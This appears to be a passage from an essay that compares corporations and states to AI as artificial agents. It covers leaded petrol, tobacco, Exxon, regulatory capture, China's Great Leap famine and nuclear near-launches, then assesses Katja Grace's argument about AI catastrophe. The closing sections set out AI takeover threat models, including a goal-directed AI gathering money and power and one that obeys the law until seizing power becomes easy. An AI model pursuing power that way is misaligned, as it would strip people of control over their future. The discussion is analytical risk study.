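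The break-up split Standard into smaller companies but did not change what they were trying to do. Shareholders received stock in all the new companies, and its value soon rose, which made Rockefeller richer. The largest company, Standard Oil of New Jersey, helped sell leaded petrol in the 1920s and later became Exxon. In 1999 it merged with Mobil, which had once been Standard Oil of New York.

### Punishing people and ending firms

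Prosecution works best when one person clearly made the decision. Stewart Parnell, who ran the Peanut Corporation of America, shipped peanut products with false certificates saying they were free of salmonella. Investigators linked nine deaths to the outbreak that followed, and in 2015 a judge sentenced Parnell to 28 years in prison.

English law used to require prosecutors charging a company with manslaughter to show that at least one very senior person was personally guilty. This rule worked badly when the fault was spread across an organisation, as it was at the company that ran the *Herald of Free Enterprise*. Prosecutors charged that company with manslaughter but could not meet the requirement, and the case collapsed in 1990. In 2007 Parliament created an offence that depends on how a company's senior managers organise its activities. This moved the law closer to List and Pettit's view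 that a group can be responsible for something when no single member is.

Ending a firm is the most drastic remedy and hard to reverse. In June 2002 a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice because its staff had shredded documents about the energy company Enron. Andersen gave up auditing public companies that summer, and most of its 28,000 American employees had to find other work. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. Prosecutors have since been more willing to settle with large companies, so a threat to end a large company is less credible than a threat to end a small one.

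### Cars

Stross credited the law with making cars safer, and American figures largely support this. In 1966, 5.5 people died for every 100 million miles driven. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts the 2025 rate at 1.10. The agency's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, down from 1.05 a year earlier. Deaths fell much less than the rate, from about 51,000 in 1966 to 36,640 in 2025, because Americans drove 3.6 times as far. At the 1966 rate, about 183,000 people would have died over the miles driven in 2025.

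For decades carmakers had blamed crashes on bad drivers. In *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), the lawyer Ralph Nader argued that manufacturers could build cars that protected people even when drivers made mistakes. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate Nader, and its president had to apologise before a Senate committee. Congress passed a safety law within a year of the book's publication. The government required seat belts in new cars by 1968, but according to ABC17 News, no state made people wear them until New York did in 1984.

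It's harder to say how many lives the law saved. NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* estimates that federal standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths from 1968 to 2019. Collision Repair Mag reports that the agency put the benefits at $17.3 trillion and the costs at about $1 trillion. But NHTSA was assessing its own work, and the death rate had been falling since the 1920s, before there were any federal standards.

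NHTSA estimates that the average vehicle in 2012 carried a 56 percent lower risk of death for its occupants than the average vehicle of the late 1950s. The overall death rate fell by about 78 percent from 1960 to 2012. Very roughly, then, better vehicles more than halved the risk, and everything else, including better roads and ambulances, halved it again.

People outside the car have done worse. The number of pedestrians killed on American roads rose from about 4,100 in 2009 to over 7,300 in 2023, and Carscoops' *US Road Deaths Are Nearing A Record Low* (2026) reports that cyclist deaths reached a 40-year high in 2025. Buyers will pay for their own protection, but the danger a tall, heavy vehicle poses to a cyclist is an externality. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that about 1.19 million people die on roads worldwide each year, around nine in ten of them in low- and middle-income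 countries.

### Leaded petrol

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. It went on sale in 1923. The next year, dozens of workers at a Standard Oil refinery were hospitalized with lead poisoning and five died, according to *World eliminates leaded petrol in ‘huge milestone’ for health, environment* (2021). Producers suspended sales, but a government committee found no good grounds for a ban and asked for more research.

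For the next four decades, the industry paid for most of that research. Its chief medical adviser, Robert Kehoe, held that some lead in the body was natural and that critics had to prove it was harmful. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that ordinary Americans carried far more lead than was natural.

American policy on leaded petrol changed only partly because of health research. In the 1970s car makers began fitting catalytic converters to meet new limits on exhaust fumes. Lead ruins these converters, so a powerful industry now needed unleaded petrol. In 1973 the government ordered refiners to start reducing lead, and from 1996 it banned leaded petrol for road use. The average level of lead in young children's blood fell from about 15 micrograms per decilitre in the late 1970s to less than 1 today.

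Elsewhere the change took longer. Less than 20 years before cars worldwide stopped using leaded petrol, 117 countries still used it, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Leaded Gasoline Use in Vehicles Has Now Officially Ended Worldwide* (2021). The United Nations Environment Programme began campaigning to abolish the fuel in 2002. In 2010 the chemical company Innospec, the last big producer of the lead additive, pleaded guilty to bribing foreign officials to keep buying it. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, used up its supplies in July 2021. The UN programme estimates that ending its use will prevent more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year (Kannampilly, *Leaded petrol runs out of gas, century after first warnings*, 2021).

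Leaded gasoline was not phased out worldwide until 97 years after the refinery deaths. Lead in the soil is only passive damage in Carlsmith's sense. But the companies selling the lead worked to keep it in use, so they are a closer precedent for AI with goals than a leaking reactor is.

### Tobacco

By the end of 1950, studies in Britain and the United States had linked smoking to lung cancer. American cigarette companies responded in January 1954 with an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, which said there was no proof that smoking caused the disease and promised to support research. Their own scientists increasingly thought that smoking did cause it. In 1963 the top lawyer at the cigarette company Brown & Williamson wrote privately that nicotine was addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it. In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress they believed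 nicotine was not addictive.

In 1998 the four largest tobacco companies settled with 46 states, which had sued to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. The companies agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years, stop using billboards and cartoons in their advertising, and dissolve their lobbying group, the Tobacco Institute. Litigation also forced them to publish millions of pages of internal documents, which would not have appeared in any company register.

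The payments rise and fall with cigarette sales, so they work much like a tax. Smokers pay for them through higher prices. The payments also give the states a financial interest in the companies' survival, like the interest the British government once had in the survival of the East India Company. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond to appeal a verdict. Many state attorneys general supported the company's request to reduce the bond, because a bankrupt company would have stopped paying the states.

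Smoking has declined all the same. About 42 percent of American adults smoked in 1965 and about 11 percent in 2023. Worldwide, the number of tobacco users has fallen by 120 million since 2010, according to PAHO's *WHO tobacco trends report*. But WHO's *Tobacco and nicotine* (2026) still puts the death toll at more than 7 million people a year, including over 1.6 million non-smokers exposed to second-hand smoke.

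### Fossil fuels

Exxon, the largest descendant of Standard Oil, had good information about the harm its products would do. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared the warming that occurred with 16 temperature projections that the company's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003. It counted a projection as accurate if the difference was within the margin of error.

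A projection can fail this test just because its makers misjudged how much carbon dioxide people would emit. So the researchers also compared the amount of warming for a given amount of extra trapped heat:

warming for doubled carbon dioxide = 3.7 × Δ*T* / Δ*F*

Here Δ*T* is the change in temperature, Δ*F* is the change in trapped heat in watts per square metre, and 3.7 is the value of Δ*F* when carbon dioxide doubles. Depending on the test, 63 to 83 percent of the projections were accurate. The projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as those of academic and government scientists.

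Exxon emphasised doubt in public. In 1997 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, told an oil conference in Beijing that the earth was cooler than twenty years earlier. Supran and Oreskes have advised some of the people suing oil companies, so they are not neutral, but anyone can check the projections against measured temperatures. Exxon's scientists also published some of their work in journals, which weakens the charge of secrecy but not the charge that the company misled the public.

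American law on greenhouse gases has recently become weaker. In February 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency withdrew its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger people, and with it all federal limits on greenhouse gases from new vehicles (EPA, *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding*, 2026). The agency relied on legal arguments and did not attack the science (Guillén and Chemnick, *5 highlights in EPA’s big climate rollback*, 2026).

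The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued the oil companies ExxonMobil and Suncor in 2018 over the local costs of climate change. The case had not come to trial when it reached the Supreme Court in October 2026. The companies' lawyer argued that only federal law can apply, while Boulder's said the case was about deception, not emissions (Drugmand 2026, *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court*). More than two dozen similar claims may depend on the outcome (Kusnetz 2026, *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies*), which remained an open question after the hearing (Ford 2026, *The Supreme Court Splinters in an Important Climate Case*). If the companies win, they will escape state law in the same year that the federal government dropped its main limits on car emissions.

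### Regulatory capture

The economist George Stigler gave the standard explanation of regulatory capture in 1971. Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million consumers $2 and earns each of four companies $50 million. Each company could sensibly spend a few million dollars lobbying for the rule, but no consumer would give up an afternoon to save $2. Regulators also depend on companies for information, and some hope to work for them later.

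Nobody has a reliable figure for how common regulatory capture is, because an industry may support a rule that also benefits the public. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss complain that scholars diagnose capture too readily. They want evidence that a rule departs from the public interest and that industry pressure is the reason.

Narrower studies suggest that industry influence is common but doesn't always make rules worse. In a 2006 study of 40 little-known American rules, Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee found that businesses had sent in more than half of the comments and that agencies tended to change the rules as businesses wanted. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to companies that later hired them and to clients of law firms that later hired them. But Sophie Shive and Margaret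 Forster found in 2017 that financial firms took fewer risks after hiring former regulators, which suggests that the firms were paying for expertise and not for past favours.

Companies often know things that regulators need to know. The US Federal Aviation Administration lets employees of aircraft manufacturers do much of the work of certifying new designs. American airlines had no passenger deaths in crashes from 2010 to 2017 under this system. But Boeing's staff did not fully explain the 737 MAX's new flight-control program to the regulator, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

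The WHO's tobacco treaty takes the opposite approach and requires governments to protect their health policies from the industry's interests. WHO's *Tobacco factsheet* (2025) counts 183 parties to the treaty, but PAHO's *Tobacco control efforts protect 6.1 billion people* (2025) warns that industry interference is rising. Limiting the industry's influence makes sense for cigarettes because the only reliable way to reduce their harm is to sell fewer, which conflicts with the industry's interests. An aircraft maker has some commercial reason to make its planes safe, since it loses customers when they crash.

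### Regulatory lag

A rule can be late for several reasons, and the delays add up:

lag = time to notice the harm + time to prove the cause + time to pass a rule + time for the rule to work

Lung cancer usually appears decades after a person starts smoking, so the first delay was long whatever the companies did. The cigarette advertisement of 1954 and Kehoe's research on lead lengthened the second. The car industry lengthened the third by fighting airbags. American regulators proposed requiring them in 1969, but after many delays and lawsuits, driver and passenger airbags became compulsory in all new cars only from the 1998 model year. Older cars without them stayed on the road for years afterward.

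The law can also catch up quickly. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, without testing whether its solvent was poisonous. The medicine killed more than 100 people, many of them children. Women's organisations were already campaigning for a stronger drug law, and Congress passed one in June 1938. CFCs, the gases used in fridges and spray cans, are an intermediate case. Two chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, and governments agreed to limit them in 1987.

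| Case | Visible harm | Identifiable culprit | Cheap substitute | Organised victims | Years from warning to strong action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Under 1 |
| Unsafe cars | Yes | After Nader's book | Yes | Partly | 1 from the book |
| CFCs | No | Yes | By the late 1980s | No | 13 |
| Leaded petrol, US | No | Yes | By the 1970s | No | 49 |
| Tobacco, US | Delayed | Yes, but disputed | No | Late | 48 |
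| Fossil fuels | Delayed | Too many emitters | Only recently | Recently | 49 so far |

Some of these entries are debatable, and six famous cases can't prove a rule. But in the quick successes, the harm was visible, people could name a culprit, and the remedy was fairly cheap. Car deaths had been visible for half a century before 1965, when people changed whom they blamed for them.

Organised victims can make a large difference when the remedy already exists. Candace Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving in 1980 after a drunk driver killed her daughter, and by 1988 every American state had a minimum drinking age of 21. The victims of lead were harder to organise, because they were mostly small children who had lost a few points of IQ, and their parents had no way of knowing.

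Companies are harder to restrain because they can hide harm and dispute the blame, and the same would be true of an AI system that could do so. Companies are less able to stop others from inventing substitutes for their products. Fossil fuels may now be reaching the point where substitutes start to replace them. Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) finds that solar power, wind power and electric vehicles are meeting two-thirds of the growth in energy demand. It projects 38.2 billion tonnes of fossil carbon dioxide for the year, 0.4 percent less than in 2025, but attributes part of the fall to the conflict in Iran and does not yet expect a lasting decline.

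## States as artificial agents: famine, war and nuclear weapons

When powerful companies were brought under control, a state nearly always did it. Parliament dissolved the East India Company, Belgium took over the Congo, and American regulators made carmakers fit seat belts. States are the most powerful organisations people have built, so the history of companies covers only the weaker artificial agents.

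### Why governments are a harder test

Grace argues, roughly, that if superhuman ability and imperfect goals were enough to threaten humanity, corporations should threaten it too, and they don't appear to. One reply is that Grace chose the wrong organisations. The largest risks should come from the most powerful agents, whether organisations or AI systems, and the governments of the United States and China are much more powerful than any company.

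An agent might end humanity's control of its future quickly, with a destructive technology, or slowly, by accumulating power until people no longer decide anything important. Governments have come closer to both than companies have. They keep thousands of nuclear weapons and have seemed close to using them several times. Some have taken almost total power over their own people, with disastrous results, although no government has ruled everyone or lasted forever.

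Companies may also look safe only because governments are stronger. No government would let a company keep nuclear weapons, and some would crush a company that threatened to become a rival. Suppose the people of a second Earth had never formed a group larger than a family, and they asked us whether larger organisations were dangerous. We would mislead them if we told them only about corporations.

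It takes a very large organisation to build a nuclear arsenal and keep it ready to fire for decades as leaders come and go, so the danger doesn't come from physics alone, though the weapons would arguably be a menace in anyone's hands. In his conversation with Lewis, Runciman says he thinks the real cause of a nuclear war would be the bureaucratic structures that turn a leader's order into a launch, rather than the mad leader people expect.

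### The Great Leap Forward

In 1958 the Chinese Communist Party under Mao Zedong began the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to turn China into an industrial power within a few years. *Great Leap into Famine* (Ó Gráda, 2011) cites estimates that put China's income per head in the mid-1950s below that of every other country with data. The state already controlled farming. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) describes how peasants lost the right to own land, trade grain or store it at home. They ate in communal kitchens from whatever remained after the state took its share, and the government stopped them from moving.

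Beijing ran the campaign through quotas for grain and steel. Provincial leaders promised to exceed them, and so did the officials below them. Anyone who reported an ordinary harvest looked disloyal if their neighbours reported huge ones. For 1958 the government announced a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes, nearly twice the roughly 200 million it later accepted. Because it thought food was plentiful, it moved farm workers to construction sites and to small furnaces that produced large amounts of useless iron.

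In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the campaign in a letter to Mao. Mao dismissed him and started a purge, after which few officials dared to report bad news. That year's harvest was about 15 percent smaller per head than the year before, and the state took a larger share of it. Village stores ran out early in 1960, and deaths peaked that spring. The government did not respond systematically until the summer. It ended the famine in 1961 by sending large amounts of grain to the countryside and importing more grain than it exported.

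### Why the grain ran out

Meng and colleagues found that the countryside as a whole had enough to eat. After the state took its share of the 1959 harvest, rural people had on average about 2,329 calories a day, nearly three times the 804 that the researchers thought necessary to prevent mass deaths. Some places must therefore have had far less. Surprisingly, death rates were higher in provinces that grew more grain per head, which was not true in other years.

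Their explanation is that the state fixed each region's contribution in advance. It estimated the coming harvest from past ones, left people enough to live and work on, and claimed the rest. If the harvest disappointed, the state could not easily adjust its claim. In simplified form:

food left = food needed − (expected harvest − actual harvest)

Suppose two districts each need 100 units of food, and both harvests are 15 percent smaller than expected:

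| | Productive district | Poor district |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 200 | 120 |
| State's claim, fixed in advance | 100 | 20 |
| Actual harvest | 170 | 102 |
| Food left | 70 | 82 |

The productive district goes hungrier because it loses more grain and the state bears none of the loss. False reports cause hunger in the same way. If officials persuade the state to expect 20 more units than the land can produce, the state takes 20 more and the district has 20 fewer to eat.

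Meng and colleagues estimate that this rigid system explains 32 to 43 percent of the deaths. Because officials had falsified harvest figures, the researchers reconstructed production from weather, soil and other data that were harder to manipulate. Their mechanism requires only that the state's claim on the harvest stay the same when the harvest fails, so it can operate without lying or fanaticism. The East India Company's land tax worked in much the same way in 1770.

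By contrast, Ó Gráda finds that the famine was worst in the poorest regions and where harvests fell furthest, and that these two factors explain about half the variation in deaths between provinces. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a province can grow a lot of grain and still be poor, and both link deaths to the shortfall. But Ó Gráda's result depends on the official shortfall data being reliable, so the reconstructed figures are probably a better guide.

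Politics also made the famine worse in some provinces, though it is hard to say by how much. Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, linked the seizure of grain to provincial leaders' careers. They reasoned that alternate members of the party's Central Committee, who could still be promoted to full membership, had more reason to impress Beijing than leaders who were already full members. They reported that political rank alone explained about 17 percent of the excess death rate. In a 2023 notice with the same title, the editors of the American Political Science Review warned that errors may make the article's core findings unreliable and that the original data are unavailable. Kung (2014), in *The Emperor Strikes Back*, compared leaders ranked just above and below the cutoff for full membership and again found a difference in how much grain they took. Meng and colleagues,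 however, found that measures of zeal for the Great Leap explained much less of the variation in deaths than productivity did. Ambition very likely caused deaths, but the 17 percent figure is not reliable.

### Counting the dead

Estimates of the death toll range from 16.5 million to 45 million. Ó Gráda says specialist demographers' estimates range from 18 to 32.5 million. The Chinese journalist Yang Jisheng estimated 36 million, according to History News Network, and the historian Frank Dikötter 45 million or more. In the *London Review of Books*, the political scientist James C. Scott writes that Dikötter's figure is 10 million above most experts' estimates but "not preposterous".

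Much of the disagreement is about how many people would have died anyway:

excess deaths = all deaths − (normal death rate × population)

China had about 650 million people, so assuming a normal death rate of 10 per thousand instead of 15 adds about 3 million deaths a year to the famine's estimated toll, or 13 million over four years. Dikötter uses 10. Ó Gráda considers this implausibly low, because the rate was probably about 25 just after the revolution of 1949. He points out that if the Communists had reduced it to 10 within a decade, they would have saved over 30 million lives. Anyone who accepts the low rate therefore has to credit the government with saving those lives.

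### A target that served nobody

The Great Leap Forward was a failure of direct alignment as well as social alignment. Mao wanted a strong industrial China, but the officials under him reported impressive figures while production fell. Leopold's system in the Congo, by contrast, did supply him with the rubber he wanted.

Unlike the officials who refused Balchen citizenship, these officials did more than passively follow rules. When collectors could not find grain that existed only in reports, party officials often concluded that peasants were hiding it and launched violent campaigns to make them hand it over. This is how a goal-pursuing artifact behaves when obstructed, but here the obstacle was a shortage of grain, so the officials were treating evidence that the quota was impossible as a reason to use more force.

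The state eventually changed its policies without an invasion or a revolution. But the peasants could not force it to, and its leaders acted only after a large share of the victims had died.

### Warheads without a treaty

A state with nuclear weapons could kill more people in an afternoon than the Great Leap Forward did in three years. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, estimates that nine states had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. They held about 9,745 of these for potential use, had 4,012 deployed with missiles and aircraft, and kept 2,100 to 2,200 on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American.

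The world total has fallen from around 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s, so states have shown they can reduce their arsenals. But most of the fall came from dismantling old warheads, and that work is slowing. In *World nuclear forces*, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that the number of warheads available for use grew by roughly 130 in a year.

The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed each country up to 1,550 deployed warheads on up to 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Russia stopped exchanging data under the treaty in 2023, although American officials did not think it had gone far above the limits. *The Aftermath*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), says that for the first time since 1972, no treaty caps these weapons. If both countries loaded as many warheads as their missiles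 and bombers can carry, their deployed arsenals could nearly double, though FAS thinks an increase that large is highly unlikely.

Donald Trump turned down Vladimir Putin's offer to keep to the main limits for another year, according to Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). On 19 November the two presidents met China's leader, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their joint statement contained no steps toward limits, and Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) adds that it gave no timetable. The next day a Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to expect formal arms control talks, according to Kommersant's *Рябков*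 (2026).

Unlike the East India Company's charter, which put an expiry date on the Company's powers, New START put one on its limits, which ended when the two governments failed to agree.

### Two near-launches

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships cornered the Soviet submarine B-59 and dropped small explosive charges to make it surface. The American crews did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine was out of touch with Moscow, and the air inside was hot and foul. According to Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have started and ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be on B-59, helped calm him, and the submarine surfaced.

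There is little evidence for the popular version, in which three officers had to agree to fire and only Arkhipov refused. Orlov's story became widely known only forty years later, and other Soviet submarine commanders doubted that Savitsky ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo. In a 1997 talk, Arkhipov described a different danger. He said that after B-59 surfaced, American aircraft flew low over it and fired their guns, and that a captain who dived at once might have believed he was under attack. Even if Savitsky gave the order, he might not have fired the torpedo, and nobody knows whether the Americans would have responded with their own nuclear weapons if he had.

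The second case is better documented. On 26 September 1983 Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet warning centre near Moscow when its computers reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm, though he was not certain. He reasoned that the Americans were unlikely to start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new satellite system. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile launches.

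Petrov could not launch anything himself. If he had reported an attack, the Soviet Union would have launched only if his superiors and then the Soviet leadership believed him. They might have waited for ground radar, which would have found no missiles, but waiting would have used up much of the time they had to respond. A false alarm was also more dangerous that month because relations with Washington were terrible and Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September. Petrov probably removed a real danger of war, but it is an exaggeration to say that he alone prevented one.

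### Judgment, procedure, deterrence and luck

Individual judgment mattered in both cases, but so did procedure. Under Soviet rules, satellite warnings went through an officer before reaching the political leadership, which allowed Petrov to use his judgment. On B-59, other senior officers were there to argue with the captain.

Deterrence is the best explanation of why leaders haven't started a nuclear war on purpose. Kennedy and Khrushchev both made concessions in 1962 because they knew how destructive a war would be. But deterrence also helps cause near-launches. A government that fears losing its missiles in a surprise attack wants to be able to fire them within minutes, which leaves little time to discover that a warning is false.

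Luck also played a part. Arkhipov could have been on another submarine, and Petrov thought that someone else in his place might have raised the alarm. He told the BBC in 2013 that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and that his colleagues were all professional soldiers, trained to obey orders.

Today's leaders may also have to act on bad information. Korda warns in SIPRI's announcement that leaders in authoritarian systems may not receive accurate data during a nuclear crisis. Officials who fear their superiors could misreport a missile warning, just as they could misreport a harvest.

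### Elections, a free press and famine

A company answers to a state, but no comparable authority governs a powerful state. Its main restraints are its own citizens and institutions, or other states.

The best-known claim for democracy as a restraint is the economist Amartya Sen's, that no famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy with a free press. Newspapers report that people are starving, and elections give the government a reason to care. Millions died in Bengal in 1943, when Britain ruled India. Independent India has had severe droughts but no famine on that scale. Mao said in 1962 that without democracy, leaders do not understand what is happening below them. Sen liked to quote this, but he noted that Mao was praising democracy only as a source of information.

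Critics have challenged the claim that famines do not occur in democracies. The political scientist Olivier Rubin examined Bihar in India in 1966–67, Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, where people died of hunger under elected governments. Defenders can reply that these were not real famines or not real democracies, but that risks making the claim true by definition. The claim holds up well for disasters on the scale of the Great Leap Forward. However, China has had no famine since 1961 despite never becoming a democracy, so elections are not the only protection.

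Sen also recognised that democracy does much less about hunger that never makes the news. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), Jean Drèze and Sen calculated that India's ordinary death rate was so much higher than China's that about every eight years the extra deaths outnumbered those in China's famine. Indian voters and journalists reacted to a sudden disaster, but not to the same number of deaths spread over ordinary years. American voters likewise reacted much faster to a poisonous medicine than to leaded petrol.

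Democracy also does little for people who cannot vote. Britain had elections and newspapers in 1943, but Bengalis had no say in them. And voters can't punish what they don't know about. The Soviet Union kept Petrov's false alarm secret, and Americans learned about the torpedo on B-59 only decades later. Democracies built nuclear arsenals as readily as dictatorships, and the United States, a democracy, is the only country to have used nuclear weapons in war.

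### Courts and rival states

Courts can stop a government that is willing to obey them. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized American steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do this, and he returned the mills even though the Court had no army to force him. Judges in Mao's China could not have stopped the grain collectors, because the party controlled the courts as well.

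Rival states can restrain a government that ignores its own people, but the death toll can be appalling. The Allies destroyed Nazi Germany in a war that killed more than 60 million people. No coalition could safely do the same to a state with a large nuclear arsenal, so military force, the strongest outside restraint on states, is least effective against the most dangerous ones. Arms control is a peaceful alternative, but it requires the consent of the states it limits.

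### What people got in return

Runciman credits modern states and corporations with helping to reduce poverty, eliminate diseases and secure peace. He told Lewis that Hobbes was right to expect large, impersonal states to make the world safer than it was during the Thirty Years War. Vaccination campaigns and clean water did much to lengthen people's lives, and both depended heavily on states. Even at the height of the Cold War, the Soviet Union and the United States both supported the campaign that eradicated smallpox.

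Sometimes the same state did both good and harm within a few years. Ó Gráda notes that before the Great Leap, China had virtually eliminated smallpox, plague and cholera and had immunised people on a large scale. This may be why most of the famine's victims died of starvation and not, as in most famines, of disease. The government could reach every village, which allowed it both to vaccinate people and to take their grain.

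Most people have probably been better off living with states so far. They live longer and more safely than their ancestors did, and no state has destroyed humanity. But one state's grain policy killed tens of millions of people, and states still keep more than 2,000 nuclear warheads on high alert.

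## Whether survival so far counts against AI catastrophe

Grace applies the usual argument for expecting an AI catastrophe to corporations and finds it implies that they will cause one too, which almost nobody expects. Her argument is more careful than simply concluding that AI, as one more powerful artificial agent, probably won't destroy humanity because no company or state has.

### Putting corporations in the place of AI

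The case that Grace examines has three premises:

1. If people build superhuman AI systems, any given system is likely to be goal-directed. Such systems are useful, so people will pay for them, and training may produce them by accident.
2. The outcomes these systems want will probably be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe. Safe and useful goals seem hard to find, goals that are useful for a while and then ruinous are easy to find, and nobody knows how to give a system exactly the goal they have chosen.
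3. If most of these systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad. The systems will take control of it, either quickly, through some destructive ability, or gradually, by accumulating money and power.

By "superhuman" Grace means somewhat more capable than the most capable human.

The same premises can be applied to corporations instead of AI. Corporations often act as if they had goals, and competition rewards them for it. Grace's example of a goal that works for a while and then does terrible harm already involves a company, one that maximizes its revenue. Founders have no reliable way to give a company exactly the goal they want. Corporations can also do many things that no individual can, so they should be able to accumulate power faster than people do. It seems to follow that corporations will very likely ruin the future. Some supporting details, such as those about machine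 learning, don't carry over, but Grace doesn't think they are essential.

Grace observes that people don't generally believe this conclusion. They think corporations cause real problems, which other organised groups can more or less keep under control. If the reasoning is wrong about corporations, at least one step must be false or incomplete, and that step might fail for AI too.

Someone could accept the conclusion instead. Runciman comes fairly close, because he thinks states and corporations may yet kill everyone. The premises also imply that things will go badly in the future, and the fact that they have gone tolerably so far cannot refute that. In 1900 nobody could have disproved a forecast of climate change by pointing out that coal companies had not yet warmed the planet much. Grace's argument therefore depends on a judgment about where corporations are heading as well as on what they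 have done. That judgment is reasonable if the fear is that a company will exterminate humanity, but less secure if it is that companies and states will gradually leave people with little say.

### The conditions that the case leaves out

Grace expects three replies: corporations are made of humans, who can rein them in to some extent; corporations aren't smart enough to destroy the world; and they aren't coherent enough. She doesn't deny any of this, but answers that the original case must then state these differences as conditions, so that it applies to AI and not to corporations.

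The condition that AI systems are not made of humans is easy to add, though they may still depend on humans in other ways. The condition about intelligence is harder to specify, because being somewhat better than one person is too low a bar. A company can already design a better airliner than the most capable engineer can.

A repaired version of the case drops the comparison with one person. In this version, people keep building more capable AI systems because they want difficult things done, such as preventing every disease or winning an election against an opponent who also has AI, until some of these systems can overpower everyone. Corporations have no comparable way to grow, because each employs a small fraction of humanity, its employees only partly share its aims, and coordinating them is expensive. The repaired case doesn't imply that corporations will take over, so Grace's objection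 doesn't apply to it. But its defenders now have to show that AI will become that powerful before people learn how to control it.

The condition about coherence also needs to be quantified. Commercial pressure and training may push AI systems toward pursuing goals consistently, but Grace points out that these pressures have finite strength and that disaster would require a certain degree of consistency. Nobody has measured either, so showing that the pressures exist doesn't show that they are strong enough to produce that much consistency.

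Elsewhere in the essay, Grace discusses a further condition, the difficulty of taking over. Ruling the universe might help her find good romance, she says, but it is so hard to do that it is never a sensible next step. She also imagines AI systems that try to increase Amazon's market share, broadly within the law. People end up buying a huge amount, but killing everyone is never the best way to sell more.

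The East India Company wanted money in both Bengal and Britain, but its methods depended on how hard conquest would be. It conquered Bengal, where victory was easy and soon paid for itself, but in Britain, where fighting the state would have been hopeless, it lobbied, paid bribes and eventually gave up its powers. An AI system that could easily take power might behave as the Company did in Bengal, even if it had obeyed the law for years while taking power was hard. Grace says that particularly evil people mostly avoid doing anything too objectionable because it isn't in their interests, but she suspects that the more capable an agent is, the narrower the range of values that incentives can keep in check.

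### Arguing from precedent

Arbital says that people who compare corporations with superintelligences make two mistakes. One, which it calls the noncentral fallacy, is to put something in a category and then treat it like a typical member, even though it lacks the features that matter. For example, it is a mistake to call vaccination an assault because a nurse sticks a needle into someone. Likewise, someone who hears that IKEA is a superintelligence may feel about superintelligence roughly as they feel about IKEA.

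The debate can also become "reference class tennis", in which one side compares AI to corporations, which humanity survived, and the other compares it to the arrival of humans among the mammoths and giant sloths, which died out. This can continue indefinitely unless someone explains which shared features produce the outcome.

Arbital's *Harmless supernova fallacy* describes a related mistake, "precedented, therefore harmless". An imaginary optimist argues that supernovas are manageable because hydrogen bombs also release great heat by fusing light elements, and governments have kept those away from terrorists. The two do belong to a common category, but the precautions that work for a bomb are useless against an exploding star.

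These criticisms are fair to anyone who thinks AI must be safe because corporations were. They apply much less to Grace, who uses corporations to find a gap in an argument and still concludes that existential risk from AI is "a reasonable concern". Arbital also makes the charges conditional on accepting its list of differences between corporations and a superintelligence, such as speed and perfect cooperation between copies. Someone who expects AI systems to remain about as powerful as companies can therefore reject the charges.

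The record might still be some evidence of safety, depending on what each theory of the danger would have led people to expect. Suppose that three theories start out equally likely. The figures are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them:

| Theory | Probability before looking at the record | Chance of surviving so far if the theory is true | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any powerful agent with bad goals ruins humanity | 33% | 5% | 2% |
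| Such an agent ruins humanity only if it can overpower all opposition | 33% | 100% | 49% |
| People can control such agents however powerful they become | 33% | 100% | 49% |

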